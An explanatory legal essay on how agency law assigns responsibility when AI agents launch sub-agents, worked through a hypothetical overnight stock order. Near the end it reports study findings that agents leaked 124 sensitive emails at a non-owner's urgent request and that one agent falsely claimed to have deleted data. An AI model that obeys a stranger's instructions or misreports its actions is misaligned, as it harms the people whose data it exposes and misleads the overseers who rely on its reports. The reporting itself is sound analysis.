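# Who counts as the initiating principal when AI agents launch other agents

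## What does it mean to ask who started an AI agent's task?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. When an AI agent spends money, enters a contract or damages someone's property, the people affected look for a person or company to hold responsible, and they usually begin with whoever started the agent's task. The initiating principal is the person or organisation they identify, for this purpose, as having started the task.

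It is easy to tell who started an AI agent's task when somebody typed a request a few minutes earlier. Often, though, no person directly started the task that went wrong. Timers have run computer programs unattended for decades, but those programs followed steps a programmer had written. An AI agent works out its own steps and can launch other agents.

### Agents, sub-agents and principals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The AI model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system, observes the result and repeats. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model generates these steps as it goes, which makes them hard to predict. Whoever sets the goal therefore does not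 have a list of the actions that will follow.

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use under its own authority, such as a shop that subscribes to an ordering assistant.

Several agents may share a large task. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides the task and hands the parts to others, and a sub-agent is an AI agent that another AI agent launches or gives work to. A delegation chain is the ordered series of people and AI agents through which a task and its permissions pass. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, and so involves accountability for the outcome.

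The word "agent" had a legal meaning before it had a technical one. A legal agent is a person or organisation that has agreed to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a shop sends a buyer to market with its chequebook, the buyer is a legal agent and the shop is the principal. The buyer may appoint a legal subagent to do part of the job, and long-standing rules govern who is responsible for the subagent's actions. As Blycha and colleagues note, nothing in the technical definition requires an AI agent to be a person in law or to have legal authority to act. We therefore can't tell from the shared name whether the legal rules apply to AI agents.

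### Three ways to start without a person

In the simplest case, a trigger (a timer, message or event) makes an AI agent start work without a fresh human instruction. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers such triggers. A user saves a prompt, selects the code and outside services that the agent may reach, and attaches one or more triggers. Depending on the trigger, the agent runs every night, when another program sends a request to a particular web address, or when someone proposes a change to the code. In a sample task from Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, the agent takes the top bug from a list at 2 a.m. each night, attempts a fix and drafts a change. When the trigger is an event, a person may start the agent without intending to or knowing that it exists. For example, a colleague might start a run by proposing a small correction to the code.

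Another AI agent can also start a task by launching the agent that performs it. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found this mainly in programming, where commercial coding agents launch worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a more open arrangement, in which the first agent picks specialist agents from different companies during the task, so no human chooses the combination. This arrangement was probably still uncommon, since Reid and colleagues had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions, but OpenAI, Google and others offer software for it.

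Finally, a trigger can start one agent, which starts a second, which starts a third. Each link puts another step between the last human decision and the last action. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misreading of the original request can travel far down such a chain, because each agent carries out any instruction that does not set off its safety filters. Makers of ordinary automation have also dealt with runaway chains. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and automate work on it, limits one kind of chain to three workflows (automated series of steps) after the first, according to its documentation, *Events that trigger workflows*. Blycha and colleagues point out that when an AI agent creates further agents, the person responsible for the first may not know that the others exist. People can also be links in the chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes AI agents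 that hire human workers for individual jobs, which blurs responsibility further.

### Dana's stock order

Suppose Dana, a shop employee, sets an AI agent to check the stock at 02:00 each night and reorder what is running low, with a $5,000 limit. Dana then leaves the firm, but the schedule keeps running. One night the agent launches four sub-agents, one of which comes from another company. Each orders $5,000 of goods, for a total of $20,000. While placing its order, the other company's sub-agent harms a third party by corrupting a wholesaler's customer records.

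There are six candidates for the initiating principal:

- Dana, who wrote the instruction and chose the limit, but who no longer works for the shop.
- The shop, whose business the agent was serving, although its managers may never have seen the instruction.
- Whoever inherited the schedule along with Dana's duties, and who could have changed or cancelled it, if they knew about it.
- The orchestrator's developer, whose product turned one nightly order into four.
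- The outside company, which supplied the sub-agent that did the harm but never dealt with Dana.
- Nobody.

Recent legal opinion gives some support for including the developer on the list. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, issued a statement on liability for AI harms under English law. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

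"Nobody" belongs there because a claimant may end up with that answer in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents interacting with people and each other, argues that when agents trigger each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute cleanly. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan observes that the statute does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact.

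### Five meanings of "started it"

Some of the disagreement comes from the verb "started," which can mean that someone authorized the task, caused it, had the power to stop it, stood to gain from it, or is named in the log.

Congress has faced this ambiguity in statutes unrelated to AI agents. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US law on commercial email, a person "initiates" a message by originating it, transmitting it, or procuring either, which includes paying or inducing another person to send it on their behalf. A company that only relays messages automatically, to addresses that someone else supplied, has not initiated them. More than one person may have initiated the same message, so it can be a mistake to look for a single initiator.

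The U.S. Code's *Electronic Fund Transfers* subchapter treats initiating a transfer, having authority for it and benefiting from it as three separate conditions. It defines an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account as one that another person initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. An exception somewhat resembles Dana's departure. If the consumer gave that person the card or code, the transfer counts as unauthorised only if the consumer had already told the bank that the person's permission was over.

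Reid and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI agents between attribution (whose actions caused the outcome), authorisation (whether the agent had a mandate from a principal) and oversight (whether a responsible human can follow what is happening and intervene).

In the stock example, authority traces back through Dana to the shop, since Dana could commit the shop's money only as its employee. It is unclear how much of that authority survived Dana's departure. On a related point, Anthropic says in its instructions for Claude Code that a trigger firing shows only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier, and does not count as the user's approval of anything the agent does during the run. The amount spent is also a problem. Under a common rule for software permissions called attenuation, permissions can shrink but never grow as they pass down a delegation chain.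 Each sub-agent kept to $5,000, but together they spent $20,000.

Cause is a broader concept. Without Dana's schedule, there would have been no orders that night. If the orchestrator had not divided the task, there might have been one order instead of four, and without the outside company's sub-agent, the wholesaler's records would be intact. All of these are causes in the ordinary sense, and a court would still have to choose among them.

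Who can stop the agent changes over time. Dana could stop it on the day the schedule began but, if the shop had closed Dana's accounts, could not on the night of the orders. By then the shop and whoever had inherited the schedule could stop it, and the outside company could presumably halt its own sub-agent. US securities law attaches liability to roughly this kind of power, since a "control person" who has power over a violator can be liable for the violation because of that power.

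The shop benefits from full shelves, but gains little or nothing from goods it did not need. The outside company and the orchestrator's developer may each earn a fee, but Dana gets nothing.

The log can conflict with all of this. A scheduled task in Claude Code belongs to one user's account, and whatever the agent does through that user's linked services appears under the user's name. If an organisation on GitHub removes a user, scheduled workflows that run under that user's name continue as long as the user's account stays active. In a shop with a comparable system, orders could still appear under Dana's name months after Dana left. The name also does not have to belong to a human. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside businesses, the "originating principal" that gives an agent its authority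 may be a person, a service or another AI agent.

Many firms cannot name even a possible initiator of an agent's task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Finds That Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments. In a second Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's.

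### What turns on the choice

The wholesaler with the corrupted records wants damages. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the UK taskforce's statement, reports that the existing law of contract or tort (civil wrongs) will govern most such claims in England and Wales. A defendant in tort is usually liable for its own fault. The main exception is vicarious liability, which makes a defendant liable for someone else's wrong even when the defendant was not at fault. The wholesaler might therefore argue that the outside company was careless, or that the shop must pay for someone else's carelessness. Either argument needs evidence. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff, a claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame.

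The suppliers who took the four orders want to know whether the orders bind the shop to pay $20,000. Here authority matters far more than cause, and it may include authority that the shop only appeared to give, since a supplier cannot see Dana's limit. If prices have risen since that night, the shop will instead want to hold the suppliers to the bargain. Blycha and colleagues warn that a firm which cannot answer such questions about its agent may be unable to enforce the agent's contracts. They quote the registration statement that Anthropic filed in November 2026 before its public offering of shares, in which the company told investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the deploying business. Anthropic also disclosed there that it may face claims for harm "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

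Even if a rule makes someone compensate the wholesaler, there may be no one to punish. Punishment requires someone it can affect and, for most serious crimes, someone who had a guilty state of mind. Dana set a spending limit and later changed jobs, and perhaps no one at the shop knew about the four orders until morning. The software can't be punished instead, because it has no body to imprison and no assets of its own to pay a fine with.

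Stopping the agent tonight requires someone with access to its controls, regardless of whom a court later blames. In Claude Code, the user who created a scheduled task can pause it, and an administrator with the "Owner" role can turn off scheduled tasks for everyone on a company's account. A shop administrator with a similar switch could prevent the next 02:00 run without knowing who Dana is. The switch might not stop a sub-agent already running on the outside company's computers.

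## Who answers for the people a legal agent appoints?

People passed work down chains of assistants and contractors long before software did, and agency law has rules for tracing an act back up such a chain. The standard US summary of those rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so its Restatement is not a statute, but American courts often adopt its wording. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that under the Restatement only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities with legal capacity can be principals or agents, which on a plain reading excludes software.

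Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that someone who chooses to do business through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice, and in return may keep the benefits. Without such a rule, a shop could keep the profit from its purchasing agent's good bargains and leave the agent to pay for the bad ones. Most of agency law fits this idea, though courts have been less willing to apply it to long chains of agents.

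### How a legal agent's act becomes the principal's

For agency to exist under § 1.01 of the Restatement, the principal must show that it wants the agent to act for it and under its control, and the agent must agree. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. It does not require a contract or a salary. A wholesaler that sells to a shop is not the shop's agent, however closely they work together, because the wholesaler sells on its own behalf.

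The agent's acts bind the principal if the agent has authority. An agent has actual authority under § 2.01 if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, and that belief accords with what the principal has communicated to the agent. A buyer who honestly but unreasonably takes "keep the shelves full" as permission to buy a warehouse has no actual authority to do so. The principal need not spell out every step. Section 2.02, which the free online law textbook Open Casebook reproduces, extends authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Asking someone to repair your brakes would normally cover ordering the parts.

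Under § 2.03, an actor has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the shop introduces Dana to its suppliers as the purchasing manager but privately tells Dana to spend no more than $5,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit could probably hold the shop to an $8,000 order. The supplier would have a much weaker case if Dana had merely claimed to be the purchasing manager, because the claim wouldn't have come from the shop.

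Liability for accidents and other torts mostly follows a different test. Section 7.07 makes an employer vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. For this purpose, an agent counts as an employee if the principal decides, or has the right to decide, how the agent does the work. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A shop would usually be liable if an employee hits a cyclist while delivering goods in its van, but not if the employee hits one after borrowing the van for a weekend away. A freelance courier who chooses the vehicle, the route and the hours may be the shop's agent without being its employee, and the shop is then not liable under § 7.07.

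Authority still matters for some torts. DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, points out in *Ratification* that a principal is vicariously liable when an agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a wrong, even if the agent is not an employee. Most such cases involve fraudulent statements or property that a customer entrusted to the agent.

### Approving an act afterwards

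A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, meaning adopt it afterwards (Restatement, chapter 4). Effective ratification binds the principal as though the agent had actual authority from the start.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. A shop that discovers an unauthorised order can wait to see whether prices rise before deciding to adopt it, while the supplier, who thinks the sale is settled, may turn other customers away. The law limits this advantage. The principal must know the material facts, adopt the whole transaction rather than only the attractive parts, and act before circumstances would make ratification unfair to the third party. In the United States, the third party may withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies. English law gives the third party no such right, because ratification applies retroactively and so overrides an earlier attempt to withdraw.

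Silence can amount to ratification if earlier dealings would lead the supplier to take it as consent. Keeping the benefit of an unauthorized act can also ratify it, but the principal's conduct has to relate to that act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The defendant's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court held that the payment did not clearly ratify the settlement, since nothing in the paperwork indicated that accepting it would approve the lawyer's deal.

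Formulations of ratification differ on how much the principal must know. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". That sounds more demanding than requiring knowledge of the material facts. Under either wording, a principal that has never heard of the people at the far end of a chain is hard to hold responsible through ratification.

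### Appointing a legal subagent

An agent generally may not pass the job on to someone else. Lawyers still quote the Latin maxim for this rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". The reason is that the principal agreed to let this particular person handle its affairs, and may have had good reasons not to choose someone else.

Under § 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. In the usual case, according to the Restatement's official comment quoted by Kolt, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal consents. This consent can be implied. For example, a shop that engages a buying company presumably expects the company's staff to do the buying. An agent may also appoint a subagent in an emergency or other unforeseen circumstance, when it cannot feasibly communicate with the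 principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. If a shop's freezers fail overnight while the owner is on a long flight, the manager could probably ask a neighbouring business to take charge of the stock and sell what will not keep.

The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent has an agency relationship with both the appointing agent and the principal, so it owes loyalty to both, must stay within its authority, and must obey lawful instructions. A subagent who takes a secret commission from a supplier has therefore wronged both of them. The principal can pursue the subagent directly or hold the appointing agent responsible, even though the subagent did the work.

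Someone an agent recruits may be a coagent rather than a subagent. A store manager who hires a cashier is filling a post for the shop, not delegating a job the manager had promised to do. The cashier becomes a coagent, meaning another agent of the shop, and the manager does not answer for the cashier's mistakes merely for having hired them, but could still be at fault for hiring carelessly. A principal can also appoint coagents directly. Under the Maine Revised Statutes' *Coagents and successor agents*, someone who signs a power of attorney may name several people, each of whom can act independently unless the document provides otherwise.

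In practice, it can be hard to tell which of these roles a person has. Kolt, who raises similar questions about AI agents that create further agents, quotes another Restatement comment on this difficulty. The same actor might be one side's agent, a subagent, both sides' agent, or a service provider who is nobody's agent, and may switch roles during a single transaction.

### A four-link chain in court

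The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these rules to a long chain of delegation in *Hossfeld v. Allstate Insurance Co.* on June 24, 2026. The case concerned the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts telemarketing. According to the National Law Review's *Are You in Good Hands?* (2026), Allstate let its insurance agents use outside telemarketers that met its standards. Two of those agents hired the firm Transfer Kings, which passed the work to another firm, Atlantic, without telling the agents or Allstate. Atlantic then called Hossfeld twelve times.

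Hossfeld's number had been on Allstate's internal do-not-call list for months. According to the trial court's opinion, *Hossfeld v Allstate Insurance Company* (2024), the insurance agents had a tool for checking numbers against that list, but outside telemarketers did not. The trial judge thought Allstate could be liable. Mondaq's *Allstate Faces Liability for Agents Calls* reports that Allstate did not dispute that the insurance agents were its legal agents or that it let them hire telemarketers. Allstate also kept a list of firms the agents could not use.

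The Seventh Circuit reversed in an opinion by Judge Amy St. Eve, requiring "appointing authority at each level" of the chain. Allstate had authorised its agents to hire telemarketers, but there was no evidence that it had authorised Transfer Kings to hire anyone. Requiring outside vendors to obey the law did not imply permission for them to appoint their own vendors. *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026) calls the ruling a significant win for companies that deal in sales leads.

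Hossfeld's other arguments, apparent authority and ratification, also failed. Apparent authority has to come from the principal's own words or conduct. The callers had generally identified themselves with Allstate, but Allstate had done nothing to suggest to Hossfeld that Atlantic spoke for it, and Hossfeld had not relied on any such appearance. The ratification argument failed because Hossfeld bought none of the hundreds of insurance policies the telemarketing campaign produced, and there was no evidence that Allstate had known Atlantic was making the calls. After investigating, Allstate barred its agents from using either firm.

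This result does not fit well with Dalley's principle. A company that lets its agents hire telemarketers can foresee that some telemarketers will subcontract, and Allstate stood to gain from the extra sales. The court nevertheless required permission at each link in the chain. That rule is easier to apply, but it gives companies some reason not to look too far down the chain, because a company that approves subcontractors may become liable for them, while one that never hears of them may not.

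However, a principal can sometimes be liable for the actions of people its contractor hired. In a 2021 case that the Illinois State Bar Association summarises, the Seventh Circuit let a claim proceed against an insurer over calls by lead generators that its contractor had hired. The plaintiff alleged that the insurer had itself given the lead generators authority, including permission to use its trade name. The court decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, while *Hossfeld* had reached the stage where evidence was needed. A company may also become a principal by ratifying what others have done. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that a student loan organisation had done this with debt collectors' calling practices.

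### California and England

California has had a statute on delegation since 1872. Under *Civil Code section 2349*, an agent may delegate only if the principal has not specifically forbidden it and one of four conditions holds: the act is purely mechanical; the agent cannot lawfully do it but the sub-agent can; delegation is the local custom; or the principal has specially authorised it. Under the exception for mechanical acts, a shop's buyer who has already chosen the goods could probably have someone else type the order without asking the shop, but could not hand over the choice of goods.

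If an agent lawfully appoints a sub-agent, California Civil Code § 2351 provides that the sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and that the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. This conflicts with the Restatement less than it may first appear, because Restatement § 3.15 concerns the appointing agent's responsibility to the principal, while § 2351 concerns responsibility to outsiders. If the appointment is unauthorised, § 2350 of the Code treats the sub-agent as the agent's own agent and leaves the principal with "no connection" to the sub-agent.

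English law makes it harder for the principal to sue a sub-agent. It starts from privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. Even when a principal has agreed to delegation, the sub-agent's contract is normally with the agent alone. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), a bank's sub-agent did not insure a customer's goods, which then burned. The customer's claim against the sub-agent failed because there was no contract between them.

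One exception is that a principal may authorise the agent to create a direct contract with the new appointee, as the court found in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878). The appointee in that case, engaged to sell a ship, secretly bought it himself and resold it, and had to hand his profit to the owner. Another exception is a claim in negligence. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), the House of Lords allowed investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to sue underwriting agents with whom they had no contract, but Lord Goff cautioned that such a duty would often be inconsistent with the way the parties had arranged their contracts. An English principal will therefore usually claim against its own agent, who can then claim against the sub-agent.

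### When authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement list the events that end actual authority, and the effect of many of them depends on what the agent knows. An agent's death ends the authority at once. An individual principal's death ends it only when the agent has notice, although a third party who already knows of the death cannot rely on the authority. If the principal loses mental capacity, authority ends when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, unless a written document preserves the authority. A company's agent generally loses authority when the company ceases to exist or begins closing.

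Either side can also end the relationship at will in most cases, even if they had agreed otherwise. A revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and a renunciation when the principal does. The agent's authority can end without any message if circumstances have changed so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For example, a buyer who finds the shop gutted by fire should not order next week's vegetables. This rule depends on the agent noticing such changes, which is one reason it poorly suits software schedules that keep running after their authors are gone.

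Apparent authority can last longer. Under § 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A shop that dismisses its purchasing manager without telling its regular suppliers may have to pay for whatever the manager orders the following week.

### Dana's order, with people in place of software

Suppose Dana, with the shop's permission, hires Lee, a freelance buyer, to reorder whatever is running low, up to $5,000 a night. Dana then leaves. Lee still has authority to buy, because Lee was working for the shop and not for Dana personally, and nobody has told Lee to stop. One night Lee passes the work to three freelance helpers and an outside purchasing company, which assigns one of its clerks. The three helpers and the clerk each order $5,000 of goods from a different supplier. While placing an order, the clerk carelessly corrupts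 a wholesaler's customer records.

Assume first that the shop had agreed to let Lee use helpers and outside firms. All four are then legal subagents of the shop. But permission to appoint people is separate from permission to spend, so Lee could not turn a $5,000 limit into $20,000 by giving each of four people the full amount. The shop is bound by the first order. It is bound by the other three only if the people who placed them had apparent authority, which they might have if, say, the shop had told the suppliers to accept orders from Lee's team. The shop would then owe $20,000 and could claim its loss from Lee, who exceeded the limit and answers to the shop for the helpers.

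The wholesaler's best claims are against the clerk, who was careless, and the purchasing company, which employed the clerk and assigned the work. The shop's consent to the appointment probably does not make it liable for the damage, since it had no right to control how the clerk worked. Lee is in a similar position, and in California could also cite § 2351.

Now assume the shop had told Lee to do the buying personally, there was no emergency, and Lee could have telephoned the manager. The helpers and the purchasing company are then agents of Lee alone, and even the first $5,000 order lacks actual authority. A supplier without a good argument for apparent authority could bring a claim against whoever placed the order. Under the California Civil Code's *Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007), anyone who acts as an agent warrants to the other party that the authority exists.

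The shop may still want some of the goods. If its manager learns how the orders came about and then puts one supplier's delivery on the shelves, the shop has probably ratified that order. It could refuse the other three because they are separate contracts, but it could not keep only the cheap half of a delivery. Until the shop decides, an American supplier who has had a better offer can withdraw from the deal.

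Whether the shop agreed to the purchasing company's involvement makes little difference to the wholesaler. The purchasing company employed the clerk and controlled the work either way, so the wholesaler's claim for the corrupted records is still against that company.

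## Is an AI agent a legal agent or a tool of the person who uses it?

When software replaces a freelance buyer and their helpers, the rules about appointing people may not apply. Section 1.04(5) of the Restatement requires principals and agents to have legal capacity, which excludes a computer program because it cannot own the stock it orders or owe money for it. The main alternative is to treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

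### The program as an instrument

Deborah DeMott wrote in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, shortly before the Restatement appeared, that the common law treats an "electronic agent" as an instrument like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and that US statutes on electronic transactions do the same.

A program's abilities do not affect whether it is a legal agent, because a legal agent must be a person. A child is a person, so a child can be a legal agent and can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the child. Maritime law sometimes holds a ship itself liable, but DeMott points out that, for the purposes of agency law, the ship does not appoint the lawyer who defends it.

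If an AI agent is a tool, launching sub-agents does not create a chain of legal agents. The rule on appointing subagents in § 3.15 does not apply, because the orchestrator is the user's software starting more software, not an agent appointing another. Whatever each sub-agent does counts as the user's own act.

The user also loses the employer's excuse that an employee was on a "frolic", the traditional word for an errand of the employee's own. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is nothing like an employee on a frolic, even when neither its designer nor its user expected the malfunction.

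In the stock example, the shop was the user, because Dana was acting as its employee when setting up the AI agent. If all four sub-agents were the shop's tools, the four orders are the shop's orders and it probably owes the suppliers $20,000, much as it would if a clerk had typed 400 instead of 100 on an order form and the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. Dana's departure changes little, because a tool, unlike a legal agent, has no authority that can end, and the AI agent is still the shop's tool if the shop leaves it running.

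The tool view removes both the frolic defence and the vicarious liability it is a defence to, because vicarious liability for accidents generally requires an employee. The wholesaler with the corrupted records would therefore normally have to show that the shop was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail without warning was using the car, but may not be at fault for the crash.

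Kolt thinks that descriptions like DeMott's are out of date. They may have fitted software that simply followed its programming, but AI agents choose their own means and can deceive people or withhold information. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, the agent has to decide what to sell, to whom and how. This is a good reason to doubt that users can foresee what their tools will do, but it does not make the tools legal agents, because § 1.04(5) depends on legal capacity rather than discretion. The law also often holds people responsible for machines they do not understand. In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives the example of a driver who uses cruise control irresponsibly and crashes.

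### Who is using the fourth sub-agent?

When one program launches another, the user can be hard to identify. Three of the four sub-agents in the stock example ran on the shop's account, so it is easy to call the shop their user. The fourth ran on the outside company's computers, with settings that the shop could probably neither see nor change. The shop may have been using this sub-agent as a tool, or it may have been the customer of a company that was using its own sub-agent, as a passenger is the customer of a taxi firm. The rule that a program is its user's instrument fits both descriptions, so it cannot settle which is correct.

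This matters most to the wholesaler. If the outside company was the user, the wholesaler should first consider whether that company was careless. Ordinary agency law could also apply again, since the shop and the company are both persons. But the company would be the shop's legal agent only if it had agreed to act on the shop's behalf and under its control. *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case that DeMott describes, suggests this would be hard to show. A sponsor had given $8,000 to the operator of a website, who posted an email accusing a woman of possessing looted paintings. The sponsor may have hoped to benefit from the site, but it was not liable for the posting because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. A shop whose software engages another company's sub-agent for a few minutes may have no more control than the sponsor did.

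In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, another of DeMott's cases, a man with no position at Recovery Express used an email address at its domain to arrange a purchase of old railcars. His cheque for more than $115,000 bounced. The court held that giving someone a company email address does not, by itself, suggest that the person can buy railcars for the company. Likewise, if the outside company's sub-agent wrote from an address at the shop's domain, the supplier who took the fourth order would need better evidence that the shop had authorised the company to buy.

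Even for the first three sub-agents, the shop was only one of the parties that shaped what they did. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which one company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes its standing instructions and connects it to tools, and the user types a request. Agency law treats each link between people as one principal and one agent, but they argue that it is unclear who counts as the principal in this arrangement.

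Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over an AI agent that supposedly acts for its user. Agency law has no good category for these developers. When a shop's orchestrator buys stock, the orchestrator's developer is not the shop's legal agent, because it never agreed to work under the shop's control. The developer is not an ordinary principal either, because the orchestrator is buying the stock for the shop.

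The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has instructed it, unseen by the user, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. If the orchestrator's developer had a similar deal with the outside company, that deal, rather than anything Dana wrote, would explain why the company's sub-agent was handling the shop's order.

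One could reply that product liability already deals with manufacturers, who always shape what their products do. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, would extend that law by treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. But a shopping agent that steers customers towards its developer's partners is working as intended, so it is awkward to call it defective. The duty of loyalty forbids a human buying for someone else from doing this, and Christina Lee would adapt such duties to developers instead of abandoning agency law. Where there is no side deal, her idea may still justify placing duties on the developer, but it gives the shop no obvious way out of the four orders.

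Legislation could make the user easier to identify. According to The Regulatory Review, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from a user, and to keep records of their actions. The shop's agent is not a consumer product, so the bill might not cover it. A similar rule for businesses would have required a record of who authorised the nightly order, although that record might still have named Dana.

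### Could software carry an agent's duties?

The law of agency can be useful even if AI agents are not legal agents. Kolt uses its rules on sub-agents as a guide to the problems that arise when AI agents launch others, but finds that the rules leave many questions open. These include when an AI agent should be free to appoint a sub-agent and whether it may appoint a human. They also include whether the sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that launched it or also to the person at the top, and what it should do if their interests conflict. Reporting matters in the stock example because each sub-agent could have correctly told the orchestrator that it had spent no more than $5,000, while nobody at the shop learned the total until morning.

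The Restatement's test for appointing a subagent also depends on what the appointing agent reasonably believes, and Kolt notes that saying what an AI agent believes is difficult and controversial. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood in its place. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can apply objective standards to AI agents that have no intentions. A reasonable buyer who read Dana's instruction would not have given four people $5,000 each. A court could reach that conclusion without examining what went on inside the orchestrator.

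Cheong and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that software cannot carry the duties of a legal agent:

- Loyalty requires the agent to know whom it serves. An AI agent processes all the text it reads in the same way, so a stranger's message can act as an instruction. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner presented a request as urgent.
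- Disclosure requires the agent to know what it has done. One agent in the same study assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, when it had only removed them from one file and still had them in its working context.
- Care requires a standard of competent work. Courts can ask what a reasonable broker would have done, but no profession of AI agents exists to supply a comparable standard.
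- Obedience requires the agent to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. AI agents miss some of the former, especially in long tasks, and users can talk them into some of the latter.

Some of this evidence will become outdated. Better models may follow instructions more reliably and keep better track of their own work, and courts could develop a standard of care as they decide more cases. Other parts of the objection do not depend on how capable the models are. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability does not deter it the way it deters a human agent. Complete loyalty to the user might not even be desirable, because it could lead an AI agent to ignore its developer's safety rules, as Cheong and colleagues point out.

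An AI agent's lack of money affects who bears the loss when it overspends. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a person who has permission to spend $100 on sending a document but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, that person owes the $50 difference. Similarly, in the all-human version of the stock example, the freelance buyer might have to cover the shop's loss on $15,000 of unauthorised orders. The orchestrator cannot pay, so the shop bears the loss unless it can recover the money from another company.

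*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law let an enslaved person, who had no legal personality, trade using a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable for other deals connected with the fund only up to its value. If the law treated Dana's $5,000 limit as such a fund, the shop would owe the four suppliers a total of $5,000, unless it had ordered the purchases. That would protect the shop at the expense of suppliers who could not see the limit.

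Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid through engineering, rather than trying to make software respond to legal duties. Much of an AI agent's work goes through APIs, which one program uses to request a service from another, and an API can refuse a request. Desai and Riedl would also train models to respect loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, and have agents explain their plans before acting so that users can catch mistakes. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai write that an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with that person.

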